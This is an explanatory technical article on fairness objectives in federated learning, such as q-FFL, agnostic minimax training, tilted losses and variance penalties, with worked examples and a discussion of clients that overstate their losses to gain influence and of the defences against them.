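# Performance-centred fairness in federated learning: equalising accuracy across clients and what that leaves out

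## How federated learning works and what "fair performance" means in it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many owners hold, without gathering the data in one place. The owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changed copy to a central server, which combines the copies into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for work on phones, where the data (typed messages, photographs) are private and plentiful. According to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), by 2019 Google was using the technique in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in QuickType. The survey also describes banks training fraud detectors together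 and hospitals training diagnostic models.

A shared model often works well for some clients and badly for others. Much of the research on fairness in federated learning treats this unevenness as the problem to solve. On this view, a model is fairer when its performance is more even across clients, or better for the worst-served client. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, call this performance-centred fairness.

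### One round of training

A model's predictions depend on a long list of numbers, its parameters, which papers write together as w. Training adjusts w so as to lower the loss, an error score that rises as predictions get worse. In federated learning this happens in rounds, and a typical round has five steps:

1. The server picks some of the clients that are available. A phone may be available only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
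2. The server sends those clients the current model.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data. It works through its examples in small batches, and after each batch it shifts w a little in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch.
4. The clients send back their results and the server averages them. It may leave out clients that are slow to answer.
5. The average becomes the new shared model.

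Avent and colleagues estimate that training a model on phones usually takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each round.

The standard version of this procedure is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed. Its aim is to find the w that minimises

f(w) = p_1 F_1(w) + p_2 F_2(w) + … + p_m F_m(w),

where m is the number of clients, F_k(w) is the average loss of the model on client k's examples, and the p_k are weights that add up to one. Usually p_k is the client's share of all the data, n_k / n. The server applies the same weights when it averages the clients' copies.

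The averaging step follows from the objective. Suppose every client takes part and makes one gradient step, from w to w − η∇F_k(w), where ∇F_k is the gradient of its loss over all its data and η is the step size. The weighted average of the results is w − η∇f(w), exactly what one step of ordinary training on the pooled data would give. FedAvg only approximates this, because each client makes many steps before the server averages. McMahan and colleagues accepted the approximation because communication was the main constraint, and in their experiments it cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

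### Whom the average favours

With p_k = n_k / n, the objective is the average loss over every example in the federation, so each client's weight is proportional to the number of examples it holds.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, w, and is trained on data from two clients. Client 1's loss is w², which is lowest at w = 0, and client 2's loss is (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. If client 1 holds 90% of the data, FedAvg minimises 0.9w² + 0.1(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 0.1. Client 1's loss is then 0.01 and client 2's is 0.81.

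Equal weights for the two clients would move w to 0.5 and give each a loss of 0.25, but equal weights do not help in general. With ten clients of the same size, nine of which do best at 0 and one at 1, the objective is the same as with the original weights, and the client that does best at 1 again has a loss of 0.81. *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind the usual definition of fairness in this field, describes both a bias towards devices with many data points and, where devices count equally, a bias towards devices of a common kind.

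This matters only because the clients' data differ. If the data were alike, each F_k would be close to f, and a model that suited one client would suit them all.

### How clients differ

Avent and colleagues distinguish two kinds of federation. In a *cross-device* federation, the clients are phones or other personal devices, possibly billions of them. Only a fraction are reachable at any time, 5% or more of those in a round are likely to drop out, and each device will probably take part at most once. In a *cross-silo* federation, the clients are some 2 to 100 institutions, which are nearly always available and which the server can address individually. The two kinds also differ in whom the model affects. Taik and colleagues point out that a phone's owner both supplies the data and is affected by the predictions, whereas a hospital or bank runs the client and uses the model on its patients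 or customers, who are the end users.

Differences between clients' data go by the name of heterogeneity, and Avent and colleagues sort them into five kinds:

- The inputs differ. People write the same words with different slants and stroke widths.
- The mix of labels differs. Kangaroos appear in Australian photographs and in zoos, and some emoji belong to one age group.
- The same label covers different inputs. A parked car in winter is under snow in some places only.
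- The same input deserves different labels. The best next word after a given phrase varies with the person and the region.
- The amount of data differs.

The fourth kind is the hardest for a shared model to handle, because no single answer can be right for two clients who disagree about the same input. Avent and colleagues suggest that some tailoring of the model to each client may be essential in this case.

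Few researchers have a real federation to experiment on, so most simulate one by dividing up a public dataset. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, adapted an earlier method so that they could adjust how much the clients' data differ. They divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, among 100 simulated clients with 500 images each. They drew each client's mix of classes at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over ways of dividing a whole into shares. A single number, the skew parameter (alpha in papers), controls the draw. When it is very large, all clients have the same mix, and as it approaches zero, each client holds images of only one class.

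FedAvg did worse as the skew grew. In the most skewed setting it reached an accuracy of 30.1%, against 86.0% for a model trained on the pooled images. Much of that loss came from the training procedure, since accuracy rose to 76.9% when Hsu and colleagues had the server carry over part of its earlier updates into each new one. These figures come from one test set with equal numbers of all ten classes, so they measure the shared model's overall accuracy but not how its accuracy varied from client to client.

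The value 0.5 is still a common choice. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) uses it to imitate the differences between real holders of medical images, and *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses it for what it calls severe heterogeneity. But two papers that report the same value may have tested quite different federations, because papers apply the parameter in different ways. Hsu and colleagues divide it among the classes, while the two 2026 papers give each class the full value. With ten classes and a parameter of 0.5, two images picked at random from one client have a 70% chance of sharing a class under the first convention and a 25% chance under the second, compared with 10% if the clients were identical. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) uses a third method, dividing each class among the clients, so that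 clients also end up with unequal amounts of data.

All of these recipes vary the mix of labels, and only the last also varies the amount of data.

### Measuring fairness by the spread of accuracy

Li and colleagues borrowed their idea of fairness from network engineering, where the problem is to share bandwidth among users. They treat the shared model as a resource that serves the devices. They measure a trained model's accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct, on each device's own test data. One model is fairer than another if its accuracy is more uniform across the devices.

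Under this definition, one model can be fairer than another, but no set level makes a model fair. Li and colleagues also say it would make no sense to demand identical accuracy from devices whose data vary so much. They aim for more uniform accuracy at the same, or nearly the same, average. The average matters because a model that is equally inaccurate on every device is also perfectly uniform.

They measure uniformity mainly by the variance, which is the average squared distance of the clients' accuracies from their mean. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) uses its square root, the standard deviation, and *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) still treats a model with lower variance as fairer.

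Another common measure is *worst-10% accuracy*, the mean accuracy over the tenth of clients with the lowest accuracy. It rises only when the worst-served clients do better, whereas variance also falls when the best-served clients lose accuracy.

The other measure is *Jain's index*, which Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*, devised for shared computer systems. For n clients with accuracies a_1 to a_n it is

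J = (a_1 + … + a_n)² / (n × (a_1² + … + a_n²)).

For n clients, Jain's index equals 1 when all have the same accuracy and 1/n when one has nonzero accuracy and the rest have zero. If ten people out of a hundred share a sum of money equally and the others get none, the index is 0.10. Jain and colleagues rejected variance because it depends on the unit, so the same payments have 10,000 times the variance in cents that they have in dollars. Halving every client's accuracy would cut the variance to a quarter, so the model would look fairer by that measure, but Jain's index would not change.

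An invented example with four clients shows the measures at work. The accuracies are percentages.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 95 | 82 |
| Client 2 | 90 | 80 |
| Client 3 | 85 | 78 |
| Client 4 | 50 | 72 |
| Mean | 80 | 78 |
| Variance | 312.5 | 14 |
| Standard deviation | 17.7 | 3.7 |
| Accuracy of the worst client | 50 | 72 |
| Jain's index | 0.953 | 0.998 |

With only four clients, the worst 10% is less than one client, so the worst client is used instead. Model B is fairer by every measure of spread and for the worst client, but the size of the gap varies widely between measures. A's variance is 22 times B's, while their Jain's indices differ by less than 0.05 because both models are far from the extreme case in which only one client has nonzero accuracy.

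Model A's mean is two points higher than model B's. From A to B, client 4 gains 22 points and the other three lose 13, 10 and 7. Whether the lower mean is acceptable depends on how strictly one reads "nearly the same average". Li and colleagues allowed the average to change by no more than 1% in their experiments, and B would not meet that limit.

The gap also depends on the clients' weights. If the four clients held 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the data, the average over all examples would be 87 for A and 79.6 for B. The gap would grow from two points to more than seven, so training that counts every example equally would favour A much more strongly.

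A model could be equally accurate at every hospital and still fail any of three other notions of fairness in federated learning. Group fairness requires that the model's predictions not disadvantage groups of people defined by traits such as sex or race. Collaborative fairness requires that clients receive rewards, which may include a better model, in proportion to what they contribute. Participation fairness requires that clients have a fair chance to take part in training, including those the server would otherwise seldom or never select.

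### How large the spread is under ordinary training

Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy varies across clients under the ordinary FedAvg objective. They used tweets from 1,101 accounts, treating each account as a client, and the task was to tell positive tweets from negative ones. Accuracy averaged 65.1%, but it was 15.9% for the worst tenth of accounts and 100% for the best tenth, and the variance was 697. Some of that spread comes from small test sets. The accounts held 53 tweets on average, and a tenth of those were used for testing, or about five per account. If the model had a true accuracy of 65% on every account, testing on five tweets each would by chance alone produce a variance of about 450.

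This objection applies less to a second dataset, which comes from 23 roadside vehicle sensors with about 1,900 examples each. Average accuracy there was 87.3%, but the worst tenth of sensors had 43.0%.

They also varied heterogeneity directly, using artificial data for 100 devices. When all devices drew their data from the same source, the variance in accuracy was 85. Most of this, too, may be chance. Devices in their main artificial dataset had 127 examples on average, of which about 13 would be used for testing, and a test set that small is enough to produce a variance of about 75. As they made the devices' data more different, the variance rose to 452 and then to 618. Between those last two settings, average accuracy barely changed, from 83.0% to 82.6%, while the accuracy of the worst tenth of devices fell from 36.8% to 25.5%.

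## Training objectives that give badly served clients more weight

FedAvg fixes each client's weight before training, usually in proportion to its share of the data. Some later methods adjust the weights during training based on each client's loss, so that clients the model currently serves badly count for more.

### Minimising the worst case

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, began with a doubt about the average itself. Phones join training only under certain conditions, so the mix of data in training may differ from the mix the model meets in use. Most of the training data might come from expensive phones, where 70% of the owners are technical users, while on the phones most people carry only 5% are. Since the right mixture is unknown, Mohri and colleagues train for the least favourable one:

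minimise over w the maximum over λ of λ_1 F_1(w) + … + λ_m F_m(w).

The weights λ_k are nonnegative and sum to one. If every such choice of weights is allowed, the worst one puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, so the objective is the largest F_k(w).

In the earlier example of ten equal clients, nine with loss w² and one with loss (w − 1)², the agnostic objective moves w from FedAvg's 0.1 to 0.5, where all ten have a loss of 0.25. The worst loss falls by more than two thirds, but the average rises from 0.09 to 0.25.

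The formula also describes a game in which a learner picks w to make the weighted loss small and an opponent picks λ to make it large. At each step of Mohri and colleagues' algorithm, the learner moves w a small step in the direction that reduces the weighted loss, and the opponent raises each λ_k by an amount proportional to client k's current loss. The algorithm then adjusts the λ_k so that they again form a valid mixture. For convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, with no false minima), they proved that after T steps the worst-case loss exceeds its lowest achievable value by an amount that shrinks like 1/√T.

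Mohri and colleagues also proved that FedAvg can serve one client worse than another however much data it has. Their proof uses two clients of equal size that see the same input. The first client's label is always 1, and the second's is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A model trained on the pooled data gives label 1 a probability of 3/4, so the loss is 0.29 for the first client and 0.84 for the second. The agnostic model gives label 1 a probability of 1/2, and both losses are 0.69. No model could bring the second client's loss below 0.69, because its labels are random. The agnostic model lowers the second client's loss by 0.14 but raises the first client's by 0.41, although the first client's label is perfectly predictable.

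### Why the guarantee is weak for small clients

A low training loss on the worst client means little if the model does badly on that client's new data. Mohri and colleagues therefore bounded the gap between the two. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true loss on a mixture λ is at most the training loss on that mixture, plus a term for the complexity of the model, plus roughly

M √(s(λ) log(1/δ) / 2n), where s(λ) = n (λ_1²/n_1 + … + λ_m²/n_m).

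Here M is the largest possible loss, n_k is the number of examples client k holds, and n is the total. The expression omits a correction for the number of mixtures considered. The *skewness* s(λ) measures how far the mixture departs from the clients' shares of the data, and equals 1 when the two agree. When all the weight is on client k, s(λ) equals n/n_k, so n cancels and only that client's own examples count.

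In one of their experiments, they divided a census dataset into 413 people with doctorates and 32,148 without, and the split shows the size of the effect. With δ at 5%, the last term of the bound is 0.007M for the pooled data and 0.06M for the doctorates alone, about nine times as much. For a phone with 50 examples it would be 0.17M, and the complexity term also grows with the skewness. Since the agnostic objective must hold for every allowed mixture, the smallest client limits the guarantee for all clients. The model may still do well on that client, but the bound guarantees little about its performance there.

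Mohri and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first restrains the opponent by penalising mixtures far from the data shares. The second groups clients, for instance by native language, and lets the opponent weight the groups. In *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*, Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted the second remedy for phones, which typically hold only a few hundred examples each. Clients report the loss and the number of examples for each group, and the server multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss. Cryptography ensures that the server sees only the totals. Ro, Chen and colleagues used this method to train a Spanish keyboard model on millions of phones.

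Grouping protects a client only if its data resemble the data of its group or a blend of several groups. If a phone's owner writes differently from the rest of the group, that phone is again only a small part of an average.

### Raising each loss to a power

The agnostic objective attends to the worst client and to nothing else. Li and colleagues wanted a dial between that extreme and FedAvg. Their objective, *q-fair federated learning* or q-FFL, is to minimise

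f_q(w) = p_1 F_1(w)^(q+1)/(q+1) + … + p_m F_m(w)^(q+1)/(q+1),

where q is zero or more and the losses are not negative. By the chain rule, the gradient of F_k^(q+1)/(q+1) is F_k^q ∇F_k. Training on this objective therefore works like ordinary training in which client k's weight is p_k F_k^q instead of p_k.

Suppose two clients have equal p_k and losses of 0.5 and 2.0. The second client's weight is then 4^q times the first's. This ratio is 1 at q = 0, which is FedAvg, 4 at q = 1, and 1,024 at q = 5, where the first client has almost no influence. As q grows without limit, the largest loss dominates and q-FFL approaches the agnostic objective. The weights change during training because a client's weight falls as its loss falls.

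In the example with ten clients, the compromise moves as follows.

| q | w | Loss of the nine | Loss of the tenth | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.105 | 0.456 | 0.140 |
| 5 | 0.450 | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.213 |
| no limit | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

No value of q is right in general. Li and colleagues suggest training with several values and choosing the one that best balances evenness and average accuracy. On their four main datasets, this gave q = 0.001, 1, 1 and 5. The smallest has almost no effect, since at q = 0.001 a client with ten times another's loss gets only 0.2% more weight.

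### The model as a resource to share out

The formula comes from *alpha-fairness*, a family of rules that network engineers use to divide bandwidth or transmission time. A user who receives an amount x has utility x^(1−α)/(1−α), or ln x when α = 1, and the network maximises the sum of utilities. Giving a user an extra unit adds about x^(−α) to the sum, so the larger α is, the more the rule favours users who have little.

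For instance, two users might share a channel that carries 1 megabit per second when the first uses it and 4 when the second does. At α = 0, the rule maximises total traffic and gives the second user all the time. At α = 1, known as proportional fairness, each user gets half the time, and their rates are 0.5 and 2. At α = 2, the rates are 0.67 and 1.33. As α grows without limit, both rates approach 0.8, the highest possible minimum. Their combined rate falls from 4 at α = 0 towards 1.6.

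q-FFL treats the shared model as a resource to be allocated among clients, and its parameter q corresponds to α in the α-fairness objective that network engineers use. Engineers maximise that objective, but Li and colleagues minimise theirs because a lower loss is better.

Alpha-fairness suits a network operator, who has limited capacity and wants every customer to have decent service. It suits a shared model less well. Channel time given to one user is lost to the others, but any number of clients can use the same model at once, and they compete only where their data pull the parameters in different directions. Bandwidth also means the same thing to every user, whereas the same loss may be poor service for a client with easy data and the best possible service for a client whose labels are mostly noise. The coin-flip client in the proof by Mohri and colleagues is an extreme case. Neither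 alpha-fairness nor q-FFL, which uses only the size of the loss, accounts for this difference.

### How q-FedAvg trains the model

Raising the losses to a power makes it harder to choose a step size for gradient training. The safe step size depends on how fast the gradient can change. The Lipschitz constant of the gradient, L, bounds that rate, and a common choice of step size is 1/L. Changing q changes the objective and therefore L, so each value of q would need its own search for a step size.

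Li and colleagues avoid this with an estimate. If F has the constant L, then near the point w the function F^(q+1)/(q+1) has a constant of at most

L F(w)^q + q F(w)^(q−1) ‖∇F(w)‖².

The two terms come from differentiating F^q ∇F. The first term reflects the change in ∇F, and the second reflects the change in the weight F^q. A single search at q = 0 gives L, and the other values needed are the losses and gradients computed during training.

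Their algorithm, q-FedAvg, uses the estimate in each round:

1. The server picks some clients, client k with probability p_k, and sends them the current model w.
2. Each client computes its loss F_k(w) and then trains the model on its own data, which gives w_k.
3. The client computes d_k = L(w − w_k). If it took a single full gradient step of size 1/L, this is exactly its gradient. After many steps it is a stand-in for the gradient.
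4. The client sends the server a weighted update, Δ_k = F_k(w)^q d_k, and a number, h_k = q F_k(w)^(q−1) ‖d_k‖² + L F_k(w)^q, which is its estimated constant.
5. The server adds up the updates and the constants, and moves the model to w − (sum of the Δ_k) / (sum of the h_k).

When q = 0, Δ_k is L(w − w_k) and h_k is L, so the new model is the plain average of the w_k, as in FedAvg.

In the example with ten clients, L is 2. Suppose all ten take part, each makes one full step, and the model starts from FedAvg's solution, w = 0.1, where FedAvg would leave it. With q = 1, each of the nine sends Δ = 0.002 and h = 0.06, while the tenth sends Δ = −1.458 and h = 4.86. The server raises w by 1.44/5.4, to 0.367. The next round lowers it to 0.327, close to the final value of 0.325.

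q-FedAvg replaces gradients with the results of local training, a step Li and colleagues call a heuristic. On their artificial dataset, it took more rounds to converge than a version in which each client sends a single gradient. They suspect that the data differed so much between clients that the clients' models drifted too far from the shared one.

### What the proofs establish about evenness

Li and colleagues proved several results on evenness, all about the clients' losses. They assumed that every client has the same weight p_k and that training finds the optimal w for the objective.

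The simplest result is that the variance of the losses is no higher at q = 1 than at q = 0. The variance is the mean of the squared losses minus the square of the mean loss. The solution for q = 1 minimises the mean of the squared losses, and the solution for q = 0 minimises the mean loss, so moving from q = 0 to q = 1 cannot raise the former or lower the latter. This holds for any losses, convex or not. But a higher average loss contributes to this result just as a lower loss for the worst client does, and the proof does not show that any particular client is better off. A similar argument shows that Jain's index, applied to the losses, does not fall.

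For other values of q, the results require strictly convex losses, which rules out neural networks. They measure evenness by entropy, which is highest when all clients have equal shares of the total. A small increase in q makes the losses more even after each has been raised to the power q. For the plain losses, Li and colleagues proved that a higher q always means more evenness, but only for the case of two clients. They conjecture that the same holds for any number of clients.

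"Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning" extends the bound by Mohri and colleagues to finite q. The extended bound keeps the term that depends on each client's own number of examples, so it is still weak for clients with few examples when q is moderate. It also does not show which q is best.

### Tilted losses and later solvers

A close relative replaces the power with an exponential. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, minimise

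(1/t) log((e^(t f_1) + … + e^(t f_N)) / N),

where the f_i are the losses of single examples, or of groups such as clients, and t is the *tilt*. An example's weight in the gradient is proportional to e^(t f_i). As t approaches zero the objective becomes the average loss, and as t grows it approaches the largest loss. For a class of models that includes linear and logistic regression, they proved that as a positive t increases, the variance of the losses and the largest loss never rise, and the average loss never falls. This covers every positive t, whereas the variance result for q-FFL compares only q = 1 with q = 0.

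With tilting, the relative weights of two clients depend on the difference between their losses, while in q-FFL they depend on the ratio. A client with a loss of 2.0 gets 4.5 times the tilted weight of a client with a loss of 0.5 at t = 1, and about 1,800 times at t = 5. If every client's loss rose by the same amount, the tilted weights would stay the same and q-FFL's would move closer together. *FedTilt* (2025) uses tilted losses in the clients' own training.

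Other work has improved how the minimax game is solved. When clients take several steps between rounds, each drifts towards the solution of its own game. *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning* (Sun and Wei, 2022) showed that with a constant step size the clients' average can settle at the wrong point, even without random noise in the gradients. Its algorithm corrects every local step by the difference between the client's gradient and the whole federation's at the start of the round. The remaining error then shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round. The proof requires an objective that curves upward in the model's parameters and downward in the opponent's choice. The plain agnostic objective is linear in λ, so it lacks the downward curve, but the penalty that Mohri and colleagues put on unusual mixtures would supply it.

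### Equal loss is not equal accuracy

All of these objectives act on loss, but researchers judge the result by how much accuracy varies across clients. Clients with similar losses can still have different accuracies, because cross-entropy depends on how confident the model is, while accuracy depends only on whether its top answer is right.

Suppose a model chooses between two labels for each example from two clients. It gives the correct label a probability of 0.58 on every example from client A. For client B, that probability is 0.9 on 80% of examples and 0.1 on the rest. Both clients have an average loss of 0.545, so every method described above gives them the same loss-based weight, even though accuracy is 100% for client A and 80% for client B.

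Ro and colleagues found the same thing on real text. They trained a model to predict the next word in posts from a programming forum, with questions and answers as the two groups. They measured loss by perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, where lower is better.

| | Perplexity, answers | Perplexity, questions | Accuracy, answers | Accuracy, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 53.1 | 43.4 | 24.5% | 27.5% |
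| Agnostic version | 51.9 | 52.7 | 25.1% | 23.5% |

The agnostic version achieved its aim on perplexity, shrinking the gap from 9.7 to 0.8 and slightly lowering the worse of the two perplexities. The accuracy gap narrowed only from 3.0 points to 1.6, and the group that had been ahead fell behind. The lowest group accuracy also fell, from 24.5% to 23.5%.

The weight F_k^q depends on a client's training loss, which can differ from its loss on new data. A large model can fit a client's few training examples almost perfectly and still perform badly on new ones, in which case the client gets less weight although it needs more. Li and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may help small clients, because reducing a client's weight once its loss is small may cause less overfitting than always giving every client the same weight. Both effects are possible, and the proofs about evenness don't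 establish either one because they concern only training loss.

### Clients that overstate their loss

When a higher loss gives a client more influence, a client can gain influence by exaggerating its loss. The server cannot check the reported loss because it never sees the data. Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues (2020), in *FedMGDA+*, pointed out that under the agnostic objective a client can take over training by scaling up its loss or adding a constant to it. They expected q-FedAvg to be less vulnerable when q is small.

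If the client with a loss of 0.5 in the earlier example reports 5.5 instead, its weight relative to the client at 2.0 grows by a factor of 11^q, which is 11 at q = 1 and about 161,000 at q = 5. Under the agnostic objective, it takes all the weight as soon as its reported loss passes 2.0. This trick does not affect FedAvg, because adding a constant to a loss leaves its gradient unchanged and FedAvg does not weight clients by their loss.

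Hu and colleagues tried the attack on the same census data as Mohri and colleagues, with the clients divided by education. The client with data on people with doctorates added a constant to its loss in every round. Accuracy under the agnostic method and under q-FedAvg fell close to that of a model trained on that client's data alone. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, such a model classified 53% of all the people in the test correctly, against 82% for ordinary training. In a second test, on small images, a malicious client multiplied its loss, and this harmed q-FedAvg more than any other method they compared.

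Hu and colleagues' own method uses the change in each client's loss from round to round, so adding a constant to the loss has no effect. It also scales every client's gradient to the same length, so multiplying the loss has no effect either. But scaling doesn't change a gradient's direction, which a client can also falsify. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with ten clients in which an attacker reversed one client's gradient and added some noise. Accuracy was much lower with the basic algorithm that Hu and colleagues built on than with a capped variant, although the two did equally well without the attack.

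The usual defence against malicious clients is to discard unusually large updates. With q-FFL, this would discard the honest clients the method is meant to help, because their updates are large too. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the case in which the server receives only the product F_k^q × (client k's update). A large product may come from a badly served client or from an attacker who has inflated an ordinary update, and the server cannot tell which from its size.

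Their defence gives the server 20 trusted, labelled examples of each class. If clients differ only in their mix of labels, an honest update is close to a weighted sum of the typical updates for each class, with non-negative weights that add up to F_k^q. The server first rejects updates whose weights have an implausibly large total, then those that fit no such sum. In the tests, ten honest clients and four attackers took part in each round, and q was 1. On small photographs, accuracy under the most damaging of seven attacks was 73.9%, against 43.8% for the best rival defence. The accuracy of plain q-FFL fell from 77.0% without an attack to 13.8% when attackers sent random noise, counting only the runs that finished. Across all four datasets, the defence rejected at most 9.7% of the updates from honest clients with high losses.

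The assumption about labels limits what this can do. If a client's correct labels differ from everyone else's for the same inputs, its updates may fit no such sum, and the server may reject it as an attacker. A shared model is also likely to serve that client badly. A client that trains honestly on deliberately chosen hard examples, however, would pass both tests and still gain weight.

An honest client with many wrong labels keeps a high loss however good the model becomes, so these objectives keep giving it extra weight. Tilted losses control this weighting with a single parameter, t. A positive t gives examples with high losses more weight, which protects those the model serves badly, while a negative t gives them less, which protects the model from bad data. The server cannot tell from the loss alone whether a client is badly served or has bad data.

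## Training objectives that penalise spread or protect every client

Under q-FFL and the agnostic objective, every client's weight is zero or more. Training may neglect a well-served client, but raising that client's loss never improves the objective. With an added penalty on the spread of losses, a well-served client's weight can become negative, and raising its loss can then improve the objective.

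### Penalising the variance of the losses

The most direct objective adds the variance of the clients' losses to their mean. For m clients that count equally, it is

V(w) = f(w) + λ × [(F_1(w) − f(w))² + … + (F_m(w) − f(w))²] / m,

where f(w) is the mean loss and λ, zero or more, sets the strength of the penalty. Malekmohammadi (2024), in *Semi-Variance Reduction for Fair Federated Learning*, took the idea from finance, where an investor weighs a portfolio's expected return against its variance.

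The gradient of the penalty is 2λ/m times the sum of (F_k − f)(∇F_k − ∇f) over the clients. The gaps F_k − f add up to zero, so the ∇f terms cancel, and the gradient of the whole objective is the average over clients of

[1 + 2λ(F_k − f)] ∇F_k.

The bracketed term is client k's weight, which is 1 under FedAvg. Some papers write the penalty with λ/2, which makes the weight 1 + λ(F_k − f).

Suppose three clients have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.8, so the mean loss f is 0.8. With λ = 1, their gradients get weights of −0.2, 0.2 and 3.0. The negative weight reverses the best-served client's gradient, so its contribution pushes the model towards a higher loss on that client's data. All three weights stay positive only if λ is below 1/(2(f − lowest loss)), which is 0.83 here. This limit changes with the losses during training.

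A negative weight may be temporary. In the earlier example of ten equal clients, nine with loss w² and one with loss (w − 1)², a penalty with λ = 10 gives each of the nine a weight of −0.6 at FedAvg's solution, w = 0.1. Training then raises w to 0.41, where their weight is positive again. The loss of each of the nine has risen from 0.01 to 0.17, while the tenth client's has fallen from 0.81 to 0.34.

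The harm lasts when no model can lower the worst-served client's loss. Suppose one client's labels are random and its loss is 1 for every model, while a second client's loss is w². With λ = 2, the penalised objective is lowest at w² = 0.5. The first client's loss is still 1 and the second's has risen from 0 to 0.5, but the variance has fallen from 0.25 to 0.06.

Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt (2025) proved in *FAIRVAR* that the variance of the losses is never higher at the penalised solution than at FedAvg's. The penalised solution minimises the sum of the mean loss and the penalty, while FedAvg's minimises the mean alone, so the penalty at the penalised solution cannot be larger. The proof does not show that any client is better off, and neither does the similar result for q-FFL at q = 1.

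### Penalising only the losses above the mean

Investors don't usually regard an unexpectedly high return as a risk, and Malekmohammadi applies the same reasoning to clients. Semi-variance reduction leaves out clients whose loss is below the mean:

S(w) = f(w) + λ × [max(F_1(w) − f(w), 0)² + … + max(F_m(w) − f(w), 0)²] / m.

The remaining gaps no longer add up to zero, so the ∇f term does not cancel. Let G be the sum of the gaps above the mean, divided by m. A client above the mean has weight 1 + 2λ(F_k − f) − 2λG, and every other client has weight 1 − 2λG. The 2λG is subtracted because raising the mean is one way to narrow the gap between the worst client and the mean.

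With losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.8 and λ = 1, G is 1/3 and the weights are 0.33, 0.33 and 2.33. All the weights stay positive until λ reaches 1.5, compared with 0.83 for the plain penalty. Above 1.5, the weights of both well-served clients become negative.

The difference between penalising variance and penalising semi-variance depends on how client losses are distributed. When nine clients in ten have the same loss and the tenth has a much higher one, the semi-variance is nine tenths of the variance, so the two penalties are almost the same. If the tenth client instead has a much lower loss, the semi-variance is only a tenth of the variance. Switching to semi-variance therefore mainly reduces the penalty when a client does unusually well.

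Malekmohammadi concludes that the semi-variance penalty does not suppress well-served clients to help the worst-off. The formula supports only a weaker claim, since every client with below-average loss still has a weight below 1. With two clients, the semi-variance is always half the variance, so in the example with random labels, λ = 4 does the same damage as λ = 2 did under the variance penalty. In Malekmohammadi's own test on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, 53% of the clients that FedAvg served better than average lost accuracy, compared with 61% under the variance penalty.

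When clients differ only in their mix of labels, the penalty rebalances the classes, and the server needs no information about which class is rare. Suppose one of ten clients holds only class 1 and the others hold only class 2. FedAvg gives class 1 a weight of 0.1. If the loss on class 1 is one unit higher than on class 2, semi-variance with λ = 1 raises that weight to 0.26.

Under both penalties, clients train as they do in FedAvg but also report their loss at the start of the round. The server then adds a correction to the plain average of their updates. It multiplies each client's gap (its loss minus the mean loss) by the difference between its update and the mean update, averages these products across clients, and multiplies the result by 2λ. For the semi-variance penalty, the server first sets negative gaps to zero.

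### Keeping the weights positive

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FedMABA*, penalise the standard deviation of the losses instead of the variance, and they do it indirectly. They let an opponent choose the clients' weights p_k, as in the agnostic objective, but only from mixtures close to equal weights:

minimise over w the maximum over p of p_1 F_1(w) + … + p_m F_m(w), where the sum of p_k log(m p_k) is at most ρ.

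The constrained quantity measures how far p is from equal weights. It is zero when the weights are equal, so ρ = 0 gives the plain average. It reaches log m when one client has all the weight, so ρ = log m gives the agnostic objective. For small ρ, the maximum is roughly the mean loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses.

For losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.8 and ρ = 0.27, the opponent's best mixture gives the clients weights of 0.42, 0.51 and 2.07, scaled to average 1. No choice of ρ can make a weight negative, so lowering one client's loss can never make the objective worse. In the example with random labels, the second client therefore keeps its loss of 0.

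After each round, FedMABA's server multiplies each client's weight p_k by a factor that grows exponentially with the client's loss, then adjusts the weights to keep them within the limit set by ρ. Clients that don't take part in a round keep their old weights, so the server mixes the weighted average of the updates with an unweighted average.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that controlling the spread does not harm the model's performance on new data. Their error bound includes the standard deviation of the clients' losses, but it uses the largest standard deviation over all possible models, so choosing a model with a small spread does not tighten the bound.

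### Penalising disagreement between gradients

FairGrad, the method that Kharaghani and colleagues propose, acts on the clients' gradients. It minimises

J(w) = f(w) + (γ/2m) × [‖∇F_1(w) − ∇f(w)‖² + … + ‖∇F_m(w) − ∇f(w)‖²],

where γ sets the strength. The penalty is zero when all clients would change the model in the same way. If that happens where the average loss is lowest, every client's gradient must be zero, because the gradients are equal and average to zero.

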